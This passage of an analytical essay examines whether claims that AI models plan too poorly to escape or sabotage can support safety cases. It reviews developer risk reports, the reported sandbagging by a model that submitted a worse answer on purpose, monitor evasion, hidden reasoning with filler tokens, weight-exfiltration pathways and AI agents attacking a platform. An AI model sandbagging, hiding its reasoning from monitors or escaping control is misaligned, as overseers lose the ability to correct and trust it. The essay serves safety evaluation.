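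By the time the pilot report came out, it no longer covered Anthropic's newest models. Most of its evidence dated from before 20 August. The company judged that the report's conclusions also applied to Claude Opus 4.1, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

### METR's review of the pilot report

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its risk report, some internal documents and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low. METR also accepted the claim about long tasks but had several minor objections to the reasoning.

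One objection was METR's view that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 answers, might make Opus 4 reliable at many software tasks that take at least an hour. METR didn't regard this as strong evidence of danger, because such scaffolds are costly and impractical, and because sabotage probably requires far more than reliability on hour-long tasks. The cost of scaffolds gives little support to an inability argument. The second reason amounts to a claim about the margin of safety, but neither METR nor Anthropic quantified the ability that sabotage requires.

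Anthropic had given three reasons to think that Opus 4 was not pretending to be unreliable. First, it had trained the model hard for better performance. Second, the model would gain little by pretending, since people give an unreliable model less access. Third, earlier models were also unreliable, so pretence would require a model to have suddenly become highly reliable and, at the same time, able and inclined to fake the old level of reliability.

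METR found Anthropic's argument about training too vague, because the model could still have held back on long tasks if most of the training used short ones. METR also disagreed that pretending to be less capable would be pointless, since a model with hidden aims might want researchers to underestimate it until it had a better opportunity. The argument from gradual progress is the best of Anthropic's three, though the jump in formal planning from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 shows that genuine ability can also change abruptly.

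Anthropic had also counted the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, as a rough sign of its limits. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about how well the model could do complex tasks, since a model can be easy to trick and still carry out a plan well.

METR's more basic complaint was that it couldn't tell how much weight Anthropic gave to the tests, the informal observations and the comparison with earlier models. Readers therefore don't know which result would have changed the conclusion, and this matters because somebody will have to reassess the claim with every new model.

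METR was less convinced by Anthropic's claim about hiding, with which it only "mostly" agreed. It wanted Anthropic to define "complex tasks", perhaps by giving the length of task that Opus 4 couldn't complete while hiding its reasoning. METR's main disagreement was that a model might act on a bad aim almost by instinct, without writing out any reasoning about it (see *What would make a planning-based inability claim robust*). This didn't change the overall conclusion, but it slightly lowered METR's confidence in it.

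### Claude Opus 4.6 and the shrinking margin

In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved weak planning from the first claim to the fourth. The first three claims were now that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. The fourth was that the model had a limited ability to reason without showing it and to carry out "complex long-term plans". Anthropic argued that these limits together would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult while its safeguards were in place.

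That last condition again makes this a control argument. Anthropic reasoned that a few acts of sabotage could cause a catastrophe only through a series of subtle and difficult steps, and that Opus 4.6 would probably be caught before completing them. Anthropic did not apply this reasoning to harm from many small, simple acts, such as doing safety research slightly badly whenever the chance arises. Each of these acts needs almost no planning, so Anthropic relied on its evidence about the model's goals instead.

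As evidence of the model's limits on long tasks, Anthropic reproduced a passage from the Opus 4.6 system card. It had written the passage to answer a different question, whether the model was skilled enough at AI research to require stricter safeguards. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they could no longer help rule out that level of skill. Anthropic based its decision mainly on the survey of 16 technical staff. After Anthropic followed up, none of them thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher (see *How scaffolds, tools and other agents supply missing planning*).

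The staff's estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They said it couldn't manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities by itself, and didn't understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. It also struggled to change its approach when it received new information and to keep track of a large codebase.

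These are real planning weaknesses, and a system would need to revise its plan after new information if a security team responded to it. But the survey question doesn't match the claim it supports, because a model could fall short of an entry-level researcher's job and still manage to escape. The job requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, which is little use for breaking into a network, and it doesn't require avoiding attention, as an escape would.

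The survey was also small. Even if the 16 were a random sample of the technical staff, a result of 0 could occur even with about one in six of all staff holding the opposite view. Their opinions are also limited by their experience with the model, which came mostly from ordinary work.

The pilot report referred to tens of minutes, and about four months later the clearest remaining weakness was in week-long tasks. Comparing the two statements exaggerates the change, because they use different standards. METR's 50% time horizons for the two models were 101 minutes and about 12 hours, a sevenfold difference.

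Anthropic called its case that the model had not crossed the research threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It said the distance to the threshold was unclear, partly because of the 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross it. A developer who doesn't know the margin can't show that it exceeds the combined effect of the elicitation gap, outside help and later gains. The margin for sabotage may have been larger, since the threshold concerned research, but Anthropic did not estimate it separately.

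Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a wider assessment of the company's activities from the same month, organises the case under the same four claims. In its summary, Anthropic says Opus 4.6 performs long software tasks "to a high standard" but is far from able to fully automate the work needed for research and development in key fields. Both statements can be true, because whether a model has "limited capabilities" depends heavily on what the developer compares it with. Fully automating research would require far more capability than most routes to escape.

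### How much of the case rested on planning

Anthropic examined eight pathways for Opus 4.6. For each, it rated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its hardest action would be, then listed the reasons for expecting the model to fail and marked each as strong, moderate or weak. It warned that the model's limits were central to many of these arguments even where it did not list them. For example, those limits made it more plausible that a simple check would catch bad behaviour.

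Weak planning appears most directly under the escape pathway. Anthropic expected that copying the weights out unnoticed would take considerable planning and knowledge of its systems. The model would then have to earn or steal enough computing power to keep running. Even if nobody tried to stop it, there was a substantial risk that it would run out of money or break down from a technical error.

This is a true inability argument because it doesn't depend on anyone catching the model. Anthropic marked it as weak and gave more weight to the model's apparent lack of motive, the chance of detection and the limited harm that an escaped copy could do.

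The pathway closest to takeover was a model distorting the information that reaches government decision-makers. Anthropic expected this to require strategic choices about what to show to whom, over many interactions, without anyone becoming suspicious. Weak planning should be most reassuring for this kind of pathway (see *Whether takeover or escape needs long planning*), but Anthropic did not list it as a reason. Anthropic relied mainly on the model's lack of motive and on governments being slow to give AI that much influence. It was reasonable to leave weak planning out, because none of the evidence under Claim 4 measured how well the model could manage people over months.

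### Plans from outside and plans shared between copies

Anthropic also considered premise 5, that nobody and nothing else supplies the planning the model lacks. A skilled attacker might tamper with the training data so that the model misbehaves in certain situations, and might include detailed instructions on what to do and how to coordinate. Anthropic conceded that this could make the model better at getting past safeguards. It answered that the model would still have to adapt to events the attacker had not foreseen, and that its own limits would then hinder it.

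This is a good answer for a pathway with many surprises, and the staff's complaint that the model coped poorly with new information supports it. It is weaker if the pathway is short or predictable, or if the attacker can stay in contact and revise the instructions. Anthropic's report covered only harm caused mainly by the model itself, so Anthropic didn't have to consider a person who gives the model continuing help. Anyone arguing that a model is unable to escape does have to consider such a person.

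A model could also get a plan from other copies of itself. Anthropic assumed that copies often could not share a complex harmful plan widely without a person or an automatic monitor noticing. If such a plan reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one human operator would probably come across it. Most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, so there would probably be time to stop the spread. The first attempt to pass on a plan might also fail, or cause odd behaviour that revealed the plan.

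The attack on Hugging Face five months later suggests that this assumption covers the wrong thing, because the agents shared small discoveries and never had to pass around a complex plan. The attack doesn't directly refute the assumption, since the agents were working in OpenAI's test environment and not in one of Anthropic's deployments.

### What was left for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which had been released only to a limited group of customers. Anthropic reported a bigger jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. In February, it had described Opus 4.6 as capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. It described Mythos Preview in the same way, but for tasks that would take "hours or days".

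Anthropic wrote that the model might be able to perform every task the risk pathways require if it had enough computing power, nobody monitored it, and it could fail and try again. Anthropic therefore stopped relying on general limits on the model's ability, and kept only the arguments that the model was poor at acting covertly and not reliable enough to succeed without repeated tries.

An inability argument has to hold under exactly those conditions, so Anthropic had given up the argument for the pathways on its list, including escape. Anthropic wrote only that Mythos Preview "may be capable" of the tasks. It had not shown that the model could escape, since a model that can do each task may still fail to complete all of them in a row. But a safety case requires positive grounds for ruling the harm out, and Anthropic no longer claimed to have them.

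The new case had two parts. One was evidence that the model would not attempt the harmful actions, and the other was that monitoring and security would stop it if it did. The ratings for the escape pathway show what changed between February and April:

| Reason for expecting little harm from an escape | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no motive to escape | Moderate | Moderate |
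| Anthropic would notice an attempt | Moderate | Weak |
| An escaped copy could do only limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security measures protect the weights | Weak | Weak |
| The model would struggle to fund and run itself | Weak | Not listed |

Anthropic dropped the last reason from the list but kept part of it in its description of the pathway. It wrote that keeping a self-sufficient operation going without detection would require sustained effort at complex tasks "likely near or beyond the limits" of the model's abilities. Anthropic had written almost the same sentence about Opus 4.6, a weaker model for which the tasks were probably harder. It didn't cite a new test of the stronger model's ability to keep such an operation going.

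Anthropic did change another of its statements about escape. It had expected Opus 4.6 to fail visibly much more often than it would succeed, but for Mythos Preview it wrote only that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt".

Some claims about weak planning remained elsewhere. One risk pathway is a rogue internal deployment, in which a model sets up an unsupervised copy of itself on the company's own computers. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably couldn't act both coherently and covertly for several months, so such a copy would risk exposing itself at some point. It also thought that secretly working out a strategy on the open internet for getting around Anthropic's internal safeguards would take more care and strategic skill than the model usually showed.

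### Tests of choosing the right moment

Anthropic had more direct evidence on one part of strategic planning, knowing when to act. It told Mythos Preview to attempt a SHADE-Arena side task only if it was confident of going unnoticed. Under the most effective prompt, the model attempted only one of the tasks and succeeded unnoticed in about 35% of its tries, much better than its usual rate. But the same prompt lowered its success rate on a similar internal test, so the good result may have been a coincidence.

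A model could also misbehave so rarely that testers never see it. Anthropic tested this ability by asking models to perform a harmless action at a particular low rate. The models had to decide separately each time, so they needed a source of randomness. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do it when the prompt contained an obvious random string or a method for producing randomness. Mythos Preview did worse than both when it had a random string, because it often second-guessed itself when its method indicated that it should act. In more realistic conditions, none of the models could do it.

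Anthropic concluded that these tests gave some evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably pick good opportunities, but noted that none of them matched the judgements a real pathway would require. Unlike results on Blocksworld and kernel speed-ups, this evidence is relevant to strategic planning. But it is weak, because the better of two results could be due to chance, and Anthropic did no fine-tuning to improve the model's performance on most of its tests of covert ability.

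A newer model doing worse than its predecessor is a warning sign of sandbagging. Anthropic thought sandbagging unlikely because the model would have needed a carefully calibrated strategy to look less dangerous without arousing suspicion, and testers had not seen it reason about one. This reasoning is close to the circular argument that Balesni and colleagues warn about, because its defense of a test of covert planning relies on the model being poor at covert planning. Anthropic also read many transcripts, which gives the argument some independent support. But in a separate evaluation, testers found one case in which Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious.

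Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered the model its best-behaved so far. It said it would probably rate the risk higher for a much more capable model with the same tendencies.

### From "very low" to "low"

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic judged some new models partly by comparing them with earlier ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, starts from the finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. The comparison saves a developer from building the whole case again, and it is sound as long as the new model is no more capable. However, any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the assessment of Opus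 5.

On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the detailed assessment.

Seven weeks later, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its official estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low." Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents are evidence of what models have done, while the earlier reports had relied partly on tasks that models failed in tests.

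According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. A saturated test can't establish premise 1, that the system does badly. The post also says Anthropic had become less confident in rating the risk from automated research "low". It describes that rating as unchanged, but Anthropic had called the same risk "very low" in February, so either the rating rose in between or the post is mistaken.

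The August report also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that appears more powerful than Mythos. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Keeping it private reduces outsiders' opportunities to misuse it, but doesn't prevent escape or rogue deployment, which both begin on the developer's own computers. Findings about the weakness of Anthropic's public models are not evidence about Model 2.

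Outsiders can apply the six premises to a model like that only if its developer publishes enough about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi started out sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic voluntarily revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a narrower inability claim in July 2026, when it stated that GPT-5.6 did not reliably carry out end-to-end cyberattacks on hardened (well-defended) targets. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol ran a small share of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An unreleased model ran the rest, and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target, so the attack doesn't prove the statement false. But the statement is about what one model does reliably, and the attack succeeded by using many agents, most of which could fail without stopping it.

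The statement also gave little information about the next model. At the beginning of September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. An argument that OpenAI's best model couldn't plan and carry out a serious attack would have held for about two months at most.

Google DeepMind's inability argument for its Gemini models relies mainly on weak stealth and situational awareness rather than weak long-term planning. In 2025, its researchers argued that a model that fails tests of both abilities is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm through scheming. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how long a plan an escape takes, but it still depends on its own version of premise 3, that every harmful pathway requires the missing abilities. A model that leaks a password by acting once on a bad aim, where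 nobody happens to be looking, may need very little of either ability.

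## What would make a planning-based inability claim robust

Readers of Anthropic's pilot report can't tell which test result would have overturned its claim about long tasks. A developer can avoid this problem by stating in advance what it claims, how it will check each part of the claim, and which results would refute it. Safety engineers have notations for this, and AI researchers have applied one of them to an inability argument about cyberattacks.

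### How a template for cyberattacks breaks down a claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The argument starts from a claim too vague to test and works down to claims about particular test scores. Some steps split a claim into parts, and the developer must then also argue that the parts cover the whole claim. Other steps replace a claim with one that is easier to check, which is justified only if the two are similar enough.

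One branch of the template runs like this:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk of familiar kinds of attack.
3. It cannot raise a technical person with no security training to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
4. With the model's help, such a person scores below apprentice level on a set of hacking exercises.
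5. The evaluators ran the tests properly and drew out the model's full ability.

Evaluators set the threshold in step 4 by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do on the exercises without the model, so that a score corresponds to a level of real skill. The reports that cite weak planning have no equivalent step. Nobody has measured how well a person has to plan to get a model's weights out of a company.

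Nobody can list unfamiliar kinds of attack in advance, so the template handles them with monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. These measures are controls, and they work poorly for open-weight models.

Goemans and colleagues also attach "defeaters" to the claims. A defeater is a specific reason why the evidence might not support a claim. For example, a hostile government might fine-tune the model on better examples than the evaluators have. They respond to this one by setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that some unexpected improvement doesn't make the model dangerous. They do not answer some other defeaters, including the developer's strong incentive not to withdraw a product.

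The template covers AI that helps human attackers, and Goemans and colleagues leave systems that act on their own for later work. They treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that developers could attach probabilities instead. Probabilities matter a lot for a planning argument because small doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

### Six requirements

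The same approach works for planning. A developer would have to do six things, each of which answers one way the argument can fail.

1. **Describe the whole system and its setting.** The description should include the model version, scaffold, tools and memory, the number of copies that can share work and everything they can reach. A claim about a single agent would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents built in July.
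2. **Derive the planning threshold from pathways.** A red team finds the easiest open pathway, and skilled people then attempt it on a replica of the real network. Their attempts show how many decisions need foresight and how many they could make by trial and error.
3. **Test easier versions of each task.** A system that always fails the full task might be one decision short of success or a hundred. The easiest versions should be ones that the system passes, since otherwise the test itself may be broken.
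4. **Report the elicitation effort.** This includes fine-tuning, the strongest available scaffolds, the money and staff time spent, and the score after each round of improvements. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to continue until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little benefit.
5. **Set an expiry date and triggers for earlier retesting.** Further training, a new tool, a larger computing budget or a jump on a related benchmark should all count as triggers. So should a better scaffold that someone else publishes, which the developer can learn about by watching public leaderboards for AI agents.
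6. **Get outside review and publish the unanswered objections.** Reviewers should see transcripts of individual runs and have a say in the choice of tasks, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks that it fails.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet for takeover, because a company can't build a replica of a government and the public that would respond realistically to months of manipulation. It can copy its own network, so the example below is about escape.

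### One claim, rewritten

"The model plans badly" is almost impossible to refute, because every model plans badly compared with something. "The model plans too badly to escape" at least names the harm, but leaves open which route, how often and until when. A developer could check the following version, in which M is the model and the numbers are only illustrative:

> For three months after testing, M will get a copy of its weights running on an outside server in fewer than 1% of runs on replicas of the company's research network. In each run, 50 unmonitored copies of M share files, use the strongest available scaffold and retry as often as a fixed computing budget allows. The evaluators give them a working tool for every step, but no plan.

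Supplying the tools lets evaluators tell weak planning from weak hacking. In a second set of runs, they should supply the plan as well. If M now succeeds, it lacked planning ability. If it still fails, the weakness is in execution, and the developer should report this.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The test covers the easiest open pathway | Two red teams, one from outside, search separately | Anyone finds an easier route |
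| Failure on the replicas implies failure on the real network | Security staff compare them, and skilled people attempt both | A method works on the real network but not on the replicas |
| M succeeds in fewer than 1% of runs | No success in 300 runs on varied replicas | One success |
| The tests drew out nearly all of M's ability | Scores stop rising after fine-tuning and work on scaffolds | A new method more than doubles the length of plan M can manage |
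| M has a fourfold margin of safety | M also fails when only a quarter of the decisions remain | Any success on that version |
| The margin lasts three months | Measured growth in similar models | Faster growth, or a retesting trigger |

The figure is 300 because a system with a true success rate of 1% would fail 300 independent runs in a row only about 5% of the time. With one success in 300, the developer could rule out only rates above about 1.6%. The replicas have to vary because 300 runs on the same one might all fail for the same trivial reason.

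Direct testing can't get much further than this. Evaluators would need about 30 million failed runs to show in the same way that the chance is below one in ten million, the target in the chatbot sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The rest of the assurance has to come from the margin of safety. Suppose the pathway needs 40 decisions that M can't make by trial and error, and evaluators create easier versions by making some of those decisions for it, leaving 20, 10 or 5. If M often succeeds when 5 decisions remain but never when 10 remain, it needs at least a fourfold improvement before the full task becomes a concern.

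A fourfold margin is two doublings. If the developer reserves one for better scaffolds, the other lasts 89 days at the fastest growth rate METR has measured, which is the reason for the three months. This calculation assumes that the number of decisions a system can manage grows as fast as its time horizon, which nobody has shown.

The rewritten claim still doesn't cover cases where a person gives M the plan. The developer would need a separate control argument that nobody with access would do so. The claim would also probably be false of the best current models, given how well Mythos Preview did in the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. The precision is useful because test results can show that the claim is false, whereas almost any result is compatible with "limited ability to carry out long-term plans".

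### A claim based on how the network works

Every subclaim so far depends on the system failing tests, which is what Feakins and colleagues object to in AI safety cases. One planning claim partly meets their objection because it rests on the network's design. The claim is that a model can't do long hidden planning, because each pass through the network allows only a limited amount of serial computation. It could give a firmer basis to statements like Anthropic's that Opus 4.6 had a limited ability to reason without showing it.

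A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, writes one token at a time, choosing each by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from lower layers, including those for earlier tokens, but a higher layer's result can reach a lower layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token on the next pass. Reasoning that takes more sequential steps than the layers can perform in one pass therefore has to go through the written text.

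The limit applies only to steps that each need the result of the one before. A network can do many operations at once, so it can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. But it can't work out the tenth move of a plan until it has computed the result of the ninth, unless it finds a shortcut.

Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn this into a number in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network's computation into basic operations on one or two numbers, such as an addition or a comparison. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such operations between two points that people can read. Since many circuits can compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so they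 calculate upper limits on the depth instead.

For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with open weights, the upper limit is

depth = 11,322 + 20 × log₂(length of the text in tokens)

which comes to 11,662 at the greatest length the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20. A hidden plan of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, would leave fewer than 12 basic operations per step. A hidden plan of 15 steps would leave more than 700 operations for each, so this limit alone doesn't rule out short plans.

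### What the theory proves

Theorists have studied the same limit by asking which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve as the input grows. *Let Me Think!* (2025) summarises the standard result that, without written steps, such a transformer can solve only the problems that a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰ can solve. Most experts believe that these circuits can't always determine whether two points in a network are connected. Determining whether a plan exists is the same problem if the points are situations and the links are reversible actions.

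Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can express more as it writes more steps. In its experiments on four arithmetic problems, transformers could express the correct solution to the three inherently serial ones only by writing out steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a 1987 result about planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. An ordinary computer can solve such problems in a reasonable time, but low-depth circuits can't if widely believed conjectures are true. The researchers infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in a single pass.

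These results have two weaknesses as evidence for a safety case. They depend on unproved conjectures, though most computer scientists strongly believe them. More seriously, the results concern inputs of unlimited size, so they imply that any given transformer fails at some size of problem, but not that it fails at the size an escape requires.

A small increase in depth can also expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can solve the connection problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, for example by running the same layers repeatedly. For an input length of a million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. Adding the same small number of written steps wouldn't help, and widening the network would help only if the width were impossibly large.

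### How much hidden planning models do

Current models seem to use much less hidden planning than their depth allows. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) examined the internals of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Models that planned represented the word "accountant" internally before writing it, which caused them to write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, they often picked a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. The ability to plan grew with model size, so these limits may not hold for larger models.

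*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict a model's later reasoning from its internal state. With five guesses allowed, the predictions were right more than half the time for the next two steps. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular pattern.

Training can extend hidden planning. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested whether models could discover hidden plans when every training problem needed the same number of steps and they got credit only for a completely correct result. They managed more steps than earlier work had suggested, but still surprisingly few. But small models that practised on shallow problems alongside deep ones had planned at least 15 hidden steps almost perfectly. The limit in these experiments came from training, not from the number of layers. A developer who tests a model without first giving it that kind of graded practice is likely to underestimate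 its hidden planning.

### Thinking while writing dots

Testers can also underestimate hidden planning by making a model answer immediately. A model may do better if it first writes filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. Each extra token gives the network another place to store and process information, even though the filler contains no reasoning.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites results showing that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than without them. In the paper's own experiments, specially trained models could do as well with dots as with written reasoning on certain tasks. Newer models benefit from filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

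Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points from filler. With filler, Opus 4.5 could also make its answers satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule without becoming less accurate at its main task. This is a very simple form of secretly pursuing a second goal, and the researchers don't claim that it would fool a monitor in a realistic case. Filler never helped as much as ordinary written reasoning, and training one model to use it better produced no lasting benefit.

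*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports the largest gain. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations where each value depends on the one before. Although the task is serial, this doesn't seem to undermine the structural claim, because filler adds room for parallel work and leaves the depth of the network essentially unchanged. Inside the model, Brauer and colleagues found the intermediate values in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. This suggests that filler made the model's usual single-pass computation more reliable rather than longer.

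They also used another language model to interpret the internal activity, and recovered the hidden intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time. But these tasks broke down neatly into a few numbers or names, and a plan for deceiving a security team would probably be much harder to read.

Filler can help a model without hidden reasoning about the question. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, it helped even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from using the question. A higher score with filler therefore doesn't prove hidden planning, but a safety case should still use that score.

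These gains are small compared with what written reasoning adds. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of one working week, taken as 40 hours, is 60 to 160 times as long as the 15 to 40 minutes estimated for it without written reasoning, though the two figures come from different tasks. The gap is large enough to support an inability claim about plans that would take a person days to devise, but not about plans that a person could devise within minutes.

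### What would void the structural claim

A new architecture could remove the limit altogether. The limit exists because information has to become readable text before it can return to the bottom of the stack, and researchers know several ways around that:

| Design | Longest chain of unreadable computation |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass through the layers |
| Looped transformer, which repeats some layers | Grows with the number of loops |
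| Recurrent blocks, which carry a hidden state from token to token | Grows with the length of the text |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds hidden states back in instead of words | One pass multiplied by the number of hidden thoughts |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between uses | No fixed limit |

If a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B had 1,000 hidden thoughts in a row, the limit would rise from about 11,700 operations to nearly 12 million.

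Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reports that part of GPT-6 Astra already uses a looped design. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Looped models can reportedly match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong incentive to copy the design and extend it. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* raises the worry that a developer could increase the number of loops with little effort. In an informal test described in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Astra could complete chains of arithmetic without writing out its reasoning that were about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The looped design may not be the cause, since Astra is also stronger in other ways.

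A developer can at least see an architectural change coming. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a version of the measure that a company can calculate before training starts. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

depth = layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 8,600. Running all its layers twice would double that to 17,200. None of the open models with written reasoning that Redwood examined exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown so slowly that one such doubling would equal years of ordinary growth. A safety case could therefore name a maximum depth and lapse automatically if the developer exceeds it. Outsiders could check this only if companies published the figure, as Redwood recommends.

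However, low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Redwood's measure deliberately ignores most later training, even training that makes the written reasoning illegible. After that training, a model could have the same depth but hide a long plan by writing it in a private code or leaving out the incriminating parts.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text and suggested that the risk might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the structural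 claim still holds for long plans. Redwood Research considers the cause of the decline in monitorability unclear but thinks greater depth could be a significant part of it.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives other reasons why the company's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise those messages, which may teach a model to write what supervisors like. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and are becoming "much smarter" without any written reasoning. Only the last reason directly weakens the claim about hidden planning, because the others make the writing less informative without making the model less dependent on it.

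### Why someone still has to read the reasoning

The structural claim, if true, shows only that a model has to write down any long plan. It doesn't show that the model can't cause harm, because a model on an unmonitored server can write down a harmful plan without anyone seeing it.

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes how the claim could fit into a larger argument. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning, which is an inability claim. The developer then shows that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made the model dangerous. This second step is a control claim, so the whole is a control argument. The written reasoning can be an incomplete or dishonest account of how the model thinks, as long as the model can't work out a dangerous plan without writing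 down something that reveals it.

A test of the first part can err in either direction. Switching off the official reasoning section still lets a model reason in its answer, and the test would then overstate its hidden ability. Forbidding all extra text can understate that ability, because it also removes filler that the model may be able to use for hidden reasoning. Schulz adds that a model might deliberately underperform on the test.

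Agents complicate this further because they act between passes. An agent can write a file, run a command and read the result, so a long plan might be spread across code comments, file names and messages to other agents. A monitor that reads only the reasoning section would miss those parts. It could in principle read all of the text, but the July agents showed that there can be a lot of it.

A planning-based inability claim does not cover harm that needs no plan, such as the almost instinctive acts that worried METR. An agent that uses an exposed password as soon as it sees one needs no long plan, hidden or written. Schulz accepts that a developer must address any such route in a separate safety case.

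### Whether any inability claim can carry a safety case

A broader objection is that none of this effort is worthwhile for frontier systems, because a safety case for them cannot rest on an inability claim. Schulz wrote in October 2025 that developers might soon be unable to rely on such claims because models were improving so fast. Six months later, Anthropic stopped relying on general limits to Mythos Preview's ability.

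There is another reason to agree, besides speed. A developer has to show it has found the easiest pathway, and Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about this kind of completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Pachocki points out that AI systems don't need to match every human ability to be dangerous, and that it is becoming harder to know exactly how capable they are. A threshold based on how people carry out a pathway could therefore be wrong, because the system might be very bad at the step people find easiest and still get around it in a way no person would try.

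These reasons are convincing against using weak planning as the main argument that the strongest models can't escape, but less so against inability claims in general. Schulz's own alternative begins with an inability claim, that the model can't plan as well without its reasoning, since reading that reasoning would otherwise provide little protection. Other controls also assume that the model can't do certain things, such as forge the logs that a monitor reads. A developer who made no inability claims would have to rely on the model's good intentions.

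Narrow claims are also easier to defend. A developer who claims "M can't devise a 40-decision escape plan without writing any of it down" has far fewer pathways to check than one who claims "M can't escape", and can test the narrower claim by preventing M from writing. Weaker models, which many companies use because they are cheap, may have a margin of safety even on the broader claim.

If a developer states what result would refute its claim, the claim can be useful even when it fails, because the failure shows when the developer needs stronger controls. This works only if the controls are ready by then and the developer is willing to use them. For the rewritten claim above, the company would have at most three months between tests, and less if a trigger came first.
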